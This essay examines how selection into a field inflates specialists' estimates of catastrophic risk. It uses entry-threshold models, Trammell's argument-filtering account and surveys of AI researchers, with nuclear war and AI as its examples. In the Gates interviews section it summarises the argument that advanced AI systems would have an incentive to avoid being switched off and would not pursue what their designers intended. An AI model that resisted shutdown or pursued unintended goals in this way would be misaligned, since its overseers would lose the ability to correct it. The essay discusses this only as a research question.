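# Selection bias in estimates of catastrophic risk from researchers who study those risks

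## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Researchers who study threats to humanity tend to give high estimates of those threats, and many of them took up the work because they already thought the danger was large. Anyone who consults them therefore faces a problem of selection bias, because the people who know most about a risk are not a random sample of those who could have studied it. This is a problem in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. It is worst for hazards so rare or so new that no one can settle how likely they are from a track record.

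A catastrophic risk is any threat of very large loss of life, whether or not the species survives. Existential risks are the subset that threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A risk specialist is someone whose work is to study one or more of these threats.

In 2011 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI), described the problem in a short post. Staff at the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it quite probable that AI would destroy the world. The people behind nuclearrisk.org, the website of the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, thought the same of nuclear war. They estimated that it was the most likely way for an American under 40 to die in the following year. The contributor accepted that Hellman was probably the world's leading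 expert on nuclear risk, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, was probably the leading expert on AI risk. But the contributor argued that each man had chosen his subject because he already rated that risk above the other, and asked whether there was a sensible way to correct for this.

Both risks could be as large as the groups studying them estimate, but at least one group must be wrong about which is larger. Expertise does not help an outsider tell which group is wrong, because both groups have it.

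The post's account of how people come to a subject is too simple for at least one of its two examples, Yudkowsky, who entered the field as an enthusiast and became alarmed later. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes years in which he planned to build advanced AI at full speed and regarded the good future it would bring as indestructible. It was not until late 2002 that he looked back at his 1997 proposals and concluded that they would have been lethal.

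The economist Bryan Caplan raised a similar puzzle from the sceptic's side. He asked people who fear one catastrophe and worry little about the others why they find that one so much more compelling. Caplan (2016) published Yudkowsky's reply, which listed statements about AI, starting with the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and asked which of them Caplan denied. Yudkowsky was in effect asking Caplan to judge the argument regardless of who made it. That is good advice for readers who can do so, but the 2011 question matters most to those who cannot, or who find each step plausible and still wonder how far to trust their own impression.

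### Three well-known estimates

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) lists three high estimates of the kind often used to argue for work on existential risk. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation would collapse by 2100 at 50%. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six. The three estimates are for different events. Only Rees's includes a collapse from which civilisation recovers, while Ord's includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their long-term potential.

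Each of the three is a personal judgement or a summary of personal judgements. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of probability. The first is how often something has happened in past observations. The second is how strongly a person believes that something will happen, and the person should be able to give reasons for the number and revise it as evidence comes in. Of the sources the paper reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. The paper classes Rees's figure among opinions given without clear reasoning.

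The Oxford figure came from an informal survey. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked people who had chosen to attend a conference on the subject for their best guesses. The median guesses for the probability of extinction were 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, 1% from nuclear war and 0.05% from a natural pandemic. Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the medians but noted that some might have meant zero. If so, the omission raised the medians. They advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt.

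Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that one in six was his "best guess", and that the evidence in his book would not compel a reader to accept his numbers. The figure also assumes that humanity will respond to the dangers as they become clear. If people mostly ignored them, his guess would be about one in three. His figure for AI, one in ten, is the product of two further judgements: a 50% chance that something more intelligent than humanity appears this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

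Researchers can estimate the risk from some hazards largely by counting. Astronomers have found about 95% of the roughly 920 near-Earth asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, and they put the chance of a strike by a ten-kilometre asteroid at about one in 1.5 million in an average century. *Homo sapiens* has also lasted some 2,000 centuries, which would be almost impossible if natural hazards carried even a 1% risk of extinction per century. Engineered pandemics and AI, the largest named entries in Ord's table, have no such record. The largest part of his total is therefore also the part that depends most on judgement, and the choice of whom to ask makes the most difference there.

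A degree of belief can still change in response to events. Ord later judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that existential risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the likely range of warming had narrowed, and that nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

Odds are more convenient than percentages for comparing estimates that differ by factors of ten or a thousand. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 1% gives odds of 0.01/0.99, or 1 to 99. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here to base 10. A probability of 1% has log-odds of about −2, and an even chance has log-odds of zero. Each increase of one unit multiplies the odds by ten.

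| Estimate | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of civilisation by 2100 (Rees) | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Human extinction by 2100 (median in Sandberg and Bostrom) | 19% | 1 to 4.3 | −0.63 |
| Existential catastrophe within a century (Ord) | 16.7% | 1 to 5 | −0.70 |
| The same, from an engineered pandemic (Ord) | 3.3% | 1 to 29 | −1.46 |
| The same, from nuclear war (Ord) | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |

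The log-odds scale suits the problem because evidence multiplies odds, and multiplying odds adds to their logarithm. Suppose someone starts at 1% and then learns a fact that is ten times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. This factor of ten is the fact's likelihood ratio. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, the probability rises to about 9%, and the log-odds rise by one unit. A bias that inflates someone's odds tenfold also adds one unit, so evidence and bias can go into the same sum, and the bias can be corrected by subtracting it.

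The scale also lets us compare the size of a bias with the uncertainty in an estimate. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be a factor of three too high or too low, which for small probabilities is about half a unit in either direction. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found this surprisingly precise for such a subject, and suspected that doubt about the order of magnitude could remain even after years of research. If MichaelA is right, a bias of a whole unit could fall within a careful author's honest uncertainty, and nobody could detect it from the number alone.

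### Selection, motive and knowledge

A specialist's high estimate may have three different explanations. The first is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because something linked to the answer filtered the people, arguments or numbers we see. Here, people who thought the risk was small chose other work. The second is motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has reason to want. The third is that the specialist knows something that others don't. Selection requires no fault in anyone's reasoning, since every member of a selected group can be careful and sincere. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

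Hellman's work on nuclear war shows how hard they are to tell apart. He helped to invent public-key cryptography in the 1970s before changing subject. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), he estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% per year. He reasons that 10% a year looks too high after some 60 years without nuclear use. He thinks 0.1% looks too low, because it would imply that present policies could last about 1,000 years, with perhaps ten crises on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis along the way. He therefore takes the order of magnitude in between, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. A constant 1% a year gives a 57% chance of a nuclear war over an 85-year life. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports a more modest public claim by Hellman, that a child born then had at least a 10% risk of dying early in a nuclear war.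 That is close to the lifetime risk implied by his lower bound of 0.1% a year.

Selection alone could produce the 1% estimate. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% a year, and engineers who have never studied it make private guesses whose base-10 log-odds follow a bell curve centered on the truth, with a standard deviation of one. About 16% of them will guess 1% or more. If only those engineers are worried enough to leave their field, every engineer who becomes a nuclear analyst will arrive with an estimate at least ten times too high, although none of them has reasoned dishonestly. Hellman's story partly fits this pattern. He recalls asking himself, soon after his work on cryptography, what the point of new algorithms was if nobody was likely to be around in 50 to 100 years.

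Motive could produce it too. Vinton Cerf, a co-inventor of the internet's protocols and Hellman's friend, reports Hellman's view that efforts to reduce the risk will languish until somebody shows it to be clearly unacceptable. Anyone who holds that view and wants the risk reduced has a reason to want a high number. But a specialist can also have a reason to want a low one, so knowing that someone has a motive is not enough to know the direction of the bias. Beard and colleagues note that Hellman openly picked his evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist", which would bias his result downwards.

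Hellman may also be right, and he can give reasons. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence without a nuclear war. The chance of such a record is about 94% if the risk is 0.1% a year and about 52% if it is 1% a year. The record is less than twice as probable at the lower risk, so it barely favours one figure over the other. Hellman therefore studies near misses, as an engineer studies burst tyres on an aircraft type that has never crashed. During the Cuban crisis of 1962, by one account, the captain of a Soviet submarine under attack ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. The account became public only in 2002. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even. Even one chance in three, spread over 66 years, averages about 0.5% a year, though some of those wars might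 have stayed conventional.

Other estimates are close to Hellman's. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* drew on historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the yearly probability at about 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. This mildly supports Hellman's estimate. The support would be stronger if the experts who contributed to the pooled figure had not come to the subject by a similar route.

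The explanations lead to different predictions. If selection is at work, specialists should have held high estimates before they began studying the risks. If motive explains the size of an estimate, the estimate should shift when the rewards change. If an estimate rests on knowledge, well-informed people with no stake in the matter should come to accept it. Hellman's own history is ambiguous. He writes that he saw the risk was unacceptable "almost as soon as" he looked at it with new eyes, which could mean either that he was already convinced or that the danger is obvious to anyone who looks.

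The difficulty remains even when researchers agree on a method. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that a laboratory accident in research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. One came from Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who favoured a moratorium on this research, and the other from Ron Fouchier, who conducted it. Both sides used the same simple model, but their estimates were more than seven orders of magnitude apart, or over seven units of log-odds. At least one estimate was badly wrong, and each side could argue that the other's interests had biased its answer.

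The 2011 question therefore contains three questions. Should we expect specialists to give high estimates whatever the true size of the risk? To the extent that we should, how can an outsider correct a particular estimate, and by how much? Does selection or motive justify dismissing the concern altogether, given that a bad reason for believing in a danger is not evidence that the danger is absent?

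## Who chooses to study a risk

Whether specialists would give high estimates regardless of the true risk depends first on who becomes a specialist. The engineers in the nuclear example, who changed field only if they guessed 1% or more, are one case of a general model of entry. In this model, people who know enough to estimate a risk go to work on it if their estimates exceed a certain level.

### A threshold for entry

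Suppose again that people's estimates, in log-odds, follow a bell curve, this time with mean *m*. Its standard deviation, *s*, measures how widely people disagree. Everyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold *T* enters the field, and everyone else does other work. Let *a* be the distance from the average opinion up to the threshold, counted in standard deviations, so that *a* = (*T* − *m*)/*s*. The average estimate among the entrants is then

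*m* + *s* × λ(*a*), where λ(*a*) = φ(*a*) / (1 − Φ(*a*)).

Here φ(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and Φ(*a*) is the share of people below *a*, so 1 − Φ(*a*) is the share who enter. The ratio λ(*a*), called the inverse Mills ratio, is how many standard deviations the entrants' average is above the population mean. It is always positive, so the entrants' average is always higher than the population's.

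Take *m* = −2, or about 1%, and *s* = 1, so that about two-thirds of people give an estimate between 0.1% and 9%. Suppose people enter only if they put the odds at 1 to 10 or higher. The threshold is then −1 and *a* is 1. The height of the curve at that point is 0.242 and the share who enter is 0.159, so λ is 1.53. The entrants' mean is −2 + 1.53 = −0.47, which is odds of about 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. Lower thresholds produce smaller shifts:

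| Odds needed to enter | *a* | Share who enter | λ(*a*) | Entrants' mean log-odds | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 | 16% | 1.53 | −0.47 | 25% |
| 1 to 100 | 0 | 50% | 0.80 | −1.20 | 6% |
| 1 to 1,000 | −1 | 84% | 0.29 | −1.71 | 2% |

The typical estimate in the last column is the mean log-odds turned back into a probability.

This calculation does not include the true risk. With the highest of these thresholds, an outsider who consulted the specialists would hear an estimate of about 25% whether the true risk was one in ten thousand or one in three, provided that opinion in the wider population was the same in both cases.

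That proviso matters because informed opinion may respond to evidence, and *m* would then be higher for a larger danger. But the specialists' estimates would change much less than *m*. Suppose the threshold stays at odds of 1 to 10 and the population's typical estimate rises from 0.1% to 9%, a hundredfold rise in the odds. The specialists' typical estimate rises only from 19% to 39%, while the field grows from about 2% of the population to half of it. So if entry did work by a fixed threshold, an outsider would learn more about informed opinion from the number of people who took up a subject than from their estimates. A fixed threshold would also explain how specialists in two risks of very different size could sound about equally alarmed.

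### When belief is one cause among several

People also take up a subject because they have the right skills, because a university advertises a post, or because they are curious. To allow for this, give each person an overall inclination to enter, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let *r* be the correlation between that inclination and the person's estimate of the risk. If *r* is 1, belief alone decides who enters, and if *r* is 0 it plays no part. People enter when their inclination exceeds *a*. Their average estimate is then higher than the population's by

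*r* × *s* × λ(*a*).

This formula is standard in economics. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that selection bias can be treated like the error from leaving a relevant variable out of an equation, and applied the idea to women's labour supply. Economists also use the formula to correct for the shift, which requires data on the people who stayed out. The lecture notes *The Heckman Sample Selection Model* derive it step by step and point out that *s* and λ are always positive, so the shift disappears only when the correlation is zero. Selection at entry will therefore not bias a field's average estimate, however small the field, if people join for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk. A negative correlation lowers the average, which could happen in a field that mostly attracts enthusiasts, as AI research once attracted Yudkowsky.

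A correlation of 0.3 is weak, with differences in belief accounting for only 9% of the variation in people's inclination to enter. Suppose that one informed person in a thousand becomes a specialist, so that *a* is 3.09 and λ is 3.37. With *s* = 1, the shift is 0.3 × 3.37 = 1.01 units of base-10 log-odds, so the typical odds still rise about tenfold. If the typical estimate in the population is 1%, the typical estimate among specialists is 9%.

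A link this weak would be hard to notice by watching individuals, because nearly all the people who are alarmed about the risk never enter the field. In this population, a person who thinks the catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening has about a 1 in 220 chance of entering the field, compared with about 1 in 1,700 for a person with the average view.

The link has a large effect on the field because few people choose the career, and those who do have an extreme inclination towards it, on average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. For every standard deviation of extra inclination, a person's estimate is higher by *r* standard deviations on average, so even a small *r* shifts entrants' estimates substantially. If half the population joined the field, entrants would average only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the same correlation would less than double the odds. The next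 table gives the factor by which entrants' typical odds exceed the population's, again with *s* = 1.

| Share who enter | λ(*a*) | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 2.2 | 10 | 48 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.96 | 2.5 | 15 | 95 |

A rough idea of how rare the career is will be enough for an outsider. At *r* = 0.3, the factor rises only from about 6 to 15 as the share falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. The correlation matters much more and is harder to estimate.

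The spread of opinion also matters, because *s* multiplies the whole shift. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.25% and 12%. If the estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds, their standard deviation is about 1.3. With *s* = 1.3, the tenfold shift becomes twentyfold. Selection can therefore distort estimates most for the risks that informed people disagree about most, which tend to be those without a track record.

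The same figures are evidence against a hard threshold for entering the field, at least for this group. A quarter of the experts put the risk at 0.25% or less, so they cannot all have needed to believe it was about 1% before entering, unless many later lowered their estimates. But they were experts on AI, and some may never have chosen to study its dangers.

Entering a field can correlate positively with a higher estimate of its danger even if nobody joins out of fear. The essay argues that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably see a serious chance that its effects will be bad. In the simplest case, the two correlations multiply. If belief in AI's power has a correlation of 0.5 with entering the field and 0.6 with the estimate of danger, *r* is 0.3. The essay offers this mechanism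 as plausible but does not measure either correlation.

Selection also distorts comparisons among specialists. Someone who entered the field with a low estimate of the risk must usually have had another strong reason to join, such as unusual talent for the work. Talent and worry will therefore tend to be negatively correlated within the field, even if they are unrelated in the wider population. If a survey found that the most talented specialists were the least worried, this would not show that talent lowers their estimates.

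### People who enter at low estimates

The threshold could be much lower than 1 to 10, because a person can have reason to work on a catastrophe without thinking it likely. Suppose a career working on the problem would remove one millionth of the risk of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that career would prevent an expected 80 deaths if the risk is 1%, and eight if it is 0.1%. Someone whose next-best career would save five lives should then work on the risk even at odds of 1 to 1,000. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept even lower odds.

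This weakens the selection effect considerably. With a threshold of 1 to 1,000, the specialists' typical odds are only about twice the population's. But the model also implies that 84% of informed people would enter, and very few do, so something other than belief must be keeping them out. Suppose that only one informed person in 840 is willing to choose a career by this kind of reasoning, and that this willingness is unrelated to their estimate. One person in a thousand then enters, as in the earlier example, but the typical odds double instead of rising tenfold. For a career this rare, a doubling corresponds to a correlation of slightly under 0.1.

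The argument from low thresholds therefore depends on why specialists are rare. Selection on belief is mild if few people weigh stakes in this way and those who do are no more alarmed than others. But people who compare expected benefits will also compare causes, and may need a much higher estimate before they choose this risk over the alternatives, especially if they end up working on whichever risk seems largest. Willingness to weigh stakes in this way may also be related to belief, since people often learn it from books and friends that also describe the danger as high. And a person who enters the field with an estimate of 0.1% must think the work can make a difference, so some of the selection will be for optimism about the work. That would leave estimates of the risk less biased and estimates of what research can achieve more biased.

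A few specialists describe their choice in terms of stakes. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports the answers of 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk. One respondent was uncomfortable giving any probability and preferred to class AI risk among the problems with the very highest expected value. This respondent thought that assigning probabilities mattered for choosing between causes but did not help people trying to solve the problem. On that view, the probability would have mattered when the respondent chose the field, even if it no longer does.

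### What entrants report about their reasons

The best data on how people come to this work are two surveys by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the first, from 2020. Its 217 respondents were mostly involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. On average, they were 20 when they first heard of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, or of related ideas. When they named the largest influences on their path, about 40% of the credit went to organisations, 30% to particular people they had dealt with, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion forums.

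Asya reports the second survey, from 2023, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They listed, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 11% named Yudkowsky's writing, and 4% named Ord's.

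These answers suggest that belief was seldom the only cause. Many respondents met the subject as students, through a club, an adviser or a friend, and someone at another university might have heard nothing about it. Such chance exposure lowers *r*. But belief can still play a part in these cases. A university group may recruit a student by persuading her that the danger is large, and a student who already finds the danger plausible is more likely to come back.

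Asya also collected career histories from eight people whose work seemed especially valuable. One of them, Max, comes close to the threshold model. He decided at high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for this to go well, before he knew anyone worked on the problem. Adam had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but did not expect anyone to build it in his lifetime. At university he joined a reading group on AI safety, made most of his close friends there and, as language models improved, became convinced that the problem was urgent. Catherine found 80,000 Hours while looking for careers advice, then made friends who worried about AI and argued with them until she became interested. Ryan began as a climate activist, went on to model nuclear winter, and turned to AI after reading *The Precipice*.

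In several of these histories, people had contact with the field before much of their concern developed. That counts against the simplest version of the model, in which people form an estimate privately and then act on it. But we cannot infer how common each route is from eight chosen cases, and people's memories of their past beliefs are not very reliable.

The surveys are also limited because their funder invited the respondents and wanted to learn whether its own grants had worked. Rose notes that the 2020 results are mainly about success stories and contain very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away. The published findings cover influences on careers, not the probabilities respondents held before they entered the field. Measuring *r* would require collecting estimates from a large group of people before any of them had chosen a career, then recording who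 took up the work.

### When the better informed give higher estimates

The entry model does not include a reason why informed people disagree, but the reason affects how much the shift should worry an outsider. If the disagreement is noise, the highest estimates are the result of errors. If people disagree because they know different things, those with the highest estimates may know something that the others have missed.

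In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 100 know a fact that multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by ten. The evidence supports odds of 1 to 100 without the fact and 1 to 10 with it. Estimates also vary at random within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 odds. If people enter the field when they estimate the odds to be at least 1 to 10, about 50 of the 100 who know the fact will enter, along with about 20 of the 900 who do not. People who know the fact then make up about 70% of the field. The specialists' typical estimate is about 18%, which puts their odds at about twice what the full evidence supports. The typical estimate across all 1,000 people is about 1.2%, which puts the odds about eight times too low. The specialists' estimates are therefore biased upwards, but they are still a better guide than those of the whole population.

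Now suppose the supposed fact is persuasive but false. The same people enter the field and give the same estimates, but the correct odds are 1 to 100. The specialists' odds are more than 20 times too high, and the wider population's are nearly right. An outsider who knows only how people entered the field would have to examine the supposed fact to tell the two cases apart.

Surveys of AI researchers link concern about catastrophic risk to familiarity with the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with basic concepts in AI safety. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* re-examined a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Researchers who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence,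 roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, saw greater existential risk in it. Learning about the danger may have raised their estimates, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read and think about it, which would produce the same pattern.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports two other patterns that are harder to explain by differences in knowledge. Researchers with five years' experience or less rated the risks higher than more experienced researchers did, so the greater worry did not come from knowledge gained through general experience of AI. Researchers who took their first degree in North America also gave higher probabilities of a very bad outcome than those who took theirs in Europe or Asia. The analysis is rough and does not control for other differences between these groups, but where someone took their first degree is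 unlikely to be evidence about whether AI is dangerous. At least some of the disagreement among researchers therefore seems to come from their backgrounds and social surroundings. To that extent, a field gains no extra knowledge by attracting the most worried researchers.

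## Who stays to hear all the arguments, and which arguments get made

Specialists can respond to doubts about how they came to their field by saying that most people who have studied the whole case for a danger accept it, and that most sceptics have not studied it. Agreement among informed people is usually evidence for a claim, but it is much weaker evidence if people stop studying a case as soon as it fails to convince them, because then almost everyone who finishes studying it is a believer.

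*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a LessWrong post, quotes the economist Philip Trammell's account of how this happens. In his account, someone meets an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money or that Sikhism is true, and hears a first round of arguments. How compelling they seem depends on their true strength plus a random error. The person drops the subject if they seem too weak, and otherwise raises objections, which an advocate answers with a second round. After a few rounds most of the people still listening are believers, but only people who happened to find the earlier arguments compelling heard the later ones.

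### Five steps

Suppose the case for expecting some catastrophe has five steps, and the conclusion follows only if all five are true. People hear the steps in order and leave at the first one they reject. The table shows how many of 1,000 people remain after each step if 60% of those who hear it accept it, and how many remain in a stronger case where 80% do.

| Step | Hear it (60% accept) | Leave at it | Hear it (80% accept) | Leave at it |
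|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 600 | 240 | 800 | 160 |
| 3 | 360 | 144 | 640 | 128 |
| 4 | 216 | 86 | 512 | 102 |
| 5 | 130 | 52 | 410 | 82 |
| Accept all five | 78 | | 328 | |

In the weaker case, 130 people hear the fifth step and 78 accept it, so 60% of those who hear the whole argument accept it. If all 1,000 had to hear every step, and those who left would have accepted the later steps at the same rate as those who stayed, only 8% would accept the whole argument.

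In the stronger case, believers make up 80% of those who hear the last step, which is a third higher than in the weaker case. They make up 33% of those who started, which is roughly four times as high. The share of starters is more informative because it depends on all five steps, while the share of finishers depends only on the fifth. An outsider who doesn't know which case she is facing learns little from meeting one believer among the finishers, because that is only 1.3 times as probable in the stronger case. If a random group had to hear every step, finding a believer in it would be about four times as probable in the stronger case. People who lose interest after the first step seldom leave any record, so the number of starters is usually unknown.

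Trammell also explains why believers in such a case feel so secure. In the weaker case there are 922 sceptics and 78 believers, but the sceptics stopped listening at five different points. Whichever sceptic a believer talks to, most people who considered that sceptic's objection rejected it, including everyone who went on to hear more. Political theorists use the term "discursive dilemma" for a related pattern, in which a majority accepts each premise of an argument but a majority also rejects its conclusion. Both sides can be honest when believers say they have an answer to every sceptic and sceptics say that most people who looked into the matter were not convinced.

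### Receptive people, weak steps and tired listeners

The example unrealistically assumes that people who accept one step are no more likely than others to accept the next. Suppose instead half of the population accepts any given step with a probability of 90% and the other half with a probability of 30%. Overall, 60% still accept the first step. But the less receptive people leave early, and acceptance among those remaining rises to 75% at the second step and 89% at the fifth. About 332 people hear the fifth step, and only four of them come from the less receptive half. A field that formed in this way would be nearly unanimous about the later steps, although half of the population would find each of them doubtful. The numbers would be the same whether the receptive people were better at following the argument or easier to persuade.

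The order of the steps also matters. The forum writer 1a3orn, in an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, argued that a movement with a weak early step will face fewer objections to its later ones. 1a3orn compared this to email fraud, in which an implausible opening story drives away everyone except the people most likely to pay. Suppose 1,000 people start on a five-step argument, and 80% of those who hear each step accept it, except for one weak step that only 20% accept. About 82 people accept the whole argument wherever the weak step comes. If it comes last, 410 people hear the final step and 20% of them accept it. If it comes first, 102 people hear the final step and 80% of them accept it. Moving the weak step from last to first also cuts the number of people who leave over one of the four stronger steps from 590 to 118. 1a3orn thought that belief systems with this structure tend to survive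 whatever their members intend.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, suggested that people may take in many of the arguments at different rates and eventually tire of the whole case, and thought this would make little difference. That depends on how patient they are. Suppose people tolerate one unconvincing step and leave at the second, and a believer is anyone who rejects at most one of the five. If each step convinces 60% of those who hear it, 475 people hear the fifth step and 71% of them are believers, compared with 34% of a random group that had to hear everything. The filter then doubles the apparent level of agreement, compared with an almost eightfold increase in the original example. But someone who leaves in this way may be unable to say which step is wrong, and believers can easily mistake that for having no objection.

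### Critics who did engage

Some critics do read the arguments and publish replies. Raemon, another commenter, at first hesitated to accept the case for AI risk because it was complicated and a clever arguer might have made it persuasive even if it were false. Raemon came to accept it over about four years, partly from reading the critics, who "didn't seem to even understand or address the main points". If able people try to refute an argument and fail badly, that is some evidence for the argument.

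Poor criticism is weaker evidence for the risk arguments than it looks, because the filter on who stays to hear them all would also produce poor criticism of a false claim. Someone who leaves at the second step and writes about it has not heard the replies that come at the third, so the criticism will seem elementary to a believer who has. Noosphere89 accepted that poor criticism should raise confidence in the arguments, but only by a limited amount. Raemon has since found critics who address most of the real points, and thinks some of their criticisms change what people should do about the risk, though not whether it is serious.

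Critics can also miss the main points because advocates disagree about what those are. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) want to answer the people who say their work will destroy the world, but complain that they can find "no standard argument to respond to". They choose a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as the closest thing to a standard statement, and object that it relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. Because the criticism targets their work, they have their own reasons to find it weak. But when a case has many versions, an advocate can nearly always say that a critic has answered the wrong one.

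None of this shows that the believers are wrong. Noosphere89 points out that in some fields a few exceptionally able people make most of the progress. A small group that disagrees with nearly everyone may consist of such people or of people misled by the filter, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### Ninety-seven researchers who heard the case

The way to avoid this filter is to present every step of the argument to people who did not choose the subject, even if they reject earlier steps. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) describes interviews from early 2022 that came fairly close to this. Vael Gates spoke to 97 researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates asked them whether and when very general AI would arrive, then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems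 will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

About 75% said at some point that advanced AI would eventually arrive. Of the 95 who responded to the argument about designers' intentions, 55 called it valid at some point, and people were also divided on the argument about switching AI off. If half accepted the second argument, and accepting each of the three claims was independent of accepting the others, about a fifth of the group would accept all three. The true share is probably higher, because people who found either argument valid were also more likely to expect advanced AI. That pattern fits the version of the model in which some people are more receptive at every step.

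The researchers who rejected the argument about designers' intentions gave varied reasons, as Trammell's account predicts. Some thought ordinary progress in AI would solve the problem, and some expected testing to catch failures before release. Others thought that people have the same problem with one another, or that a system's aims need not match its designers' perfectly. An advocate of the argument could prepare an answer to each objection and still be outnumbered by the people who held at least one of them.

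The interviews also filtered people slightly. Gates was less likely to ask researchers about their interest in working on AI alignment, the problem of making systems do what their designers intend, if they had already rejected the earlier arguments, because the question might cause frustration. Of the 55 people with an answer on record, 13 were potentially interested, which is 24% of those who finished the arguments but only 13% of everyone interviewed, a figure close to the share of those who started. Gates also asked the question less often in the earlier interviews, so the count may miss a few interested people.

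One result counts against a simple reading of Trammell's model, because it implies that some people who would leave at the first step may accept it if they stay. Thirty researchers said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might. The analysts checked four of these nine conversations and found that the estimate came later, which suggests that the researchers had changed their minds. If 30% of those who reject each step in the five-step example later accepted it, the share of starters who end up believing would rise from 8% to 19%. The filter would then exclude some potential believers as well as many sceptics. But a long conversation with an interviewer who takes the danger seriously puts some social pressure on people to agree.

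The most common reason researchers gave for saying that advanced AI would never arrive was that they could not see how the progress at the time would lead to it. The interviews took place months before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has advanced enormously since. The claim that advanced AI will arrive now looks much stronger, but researchers who dropped the subject in 2022 because they doubted it may never have gone back to hear the other steps in the argument.

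*Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, which analyses the same interviews, reports that researchers who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a link between concern and familiarity with safety concepts. Both links would appear if people who found the arguments unconvincing stopped listening early, but they would also appear if learning about AI safety made people more concerned.

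### Who works on the objections

When people leave a subject, they don't develop the objections they might have raised if they had stayed. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 10%, was uneasy about much higher estimates partly for this reason. A small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community had put the same effort into looking for arguments that it is not.

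Other forecasters in Sempere's group, Samotsvety, compared this with Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of the faith. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than refuting it, so apologists have an answer to every common objection, while their opponents have often not heard the apologists' best arguments. Even a fair-minded reader may then conclude that the apologists have the better case. One forecaster recalled needing time to understand what Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God claimed and more time to see why they failed, and few people who doubt the conclusion will spend that time.

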